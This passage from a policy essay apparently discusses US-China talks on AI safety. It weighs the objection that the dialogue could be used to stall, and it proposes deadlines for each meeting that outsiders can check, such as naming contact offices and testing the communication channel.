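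Kimmel also takes seriously the objection that talks can be used to stall. China may want to delay changes in some areas, and both governments may like a dialogue that makes them look responsible while nothing happens. But stalling harms the other side mainly when that side puts off a decision because talks are under way. The United States tightened its chip rules only days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the dialogue had not stopped it from acting. Neither government should postpone its own safety rules for the sake of the talks.

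Each meeting should also have a task that outsiders can confirm was completed. The two sides could name their contact offices by the end of the next round, then test the channel and exchange comments on a first draft by the following round. If they miss two such deadlines in a row and announce only that the discussion was constructive, they should keep only the incident line and move their experts to more useful work.
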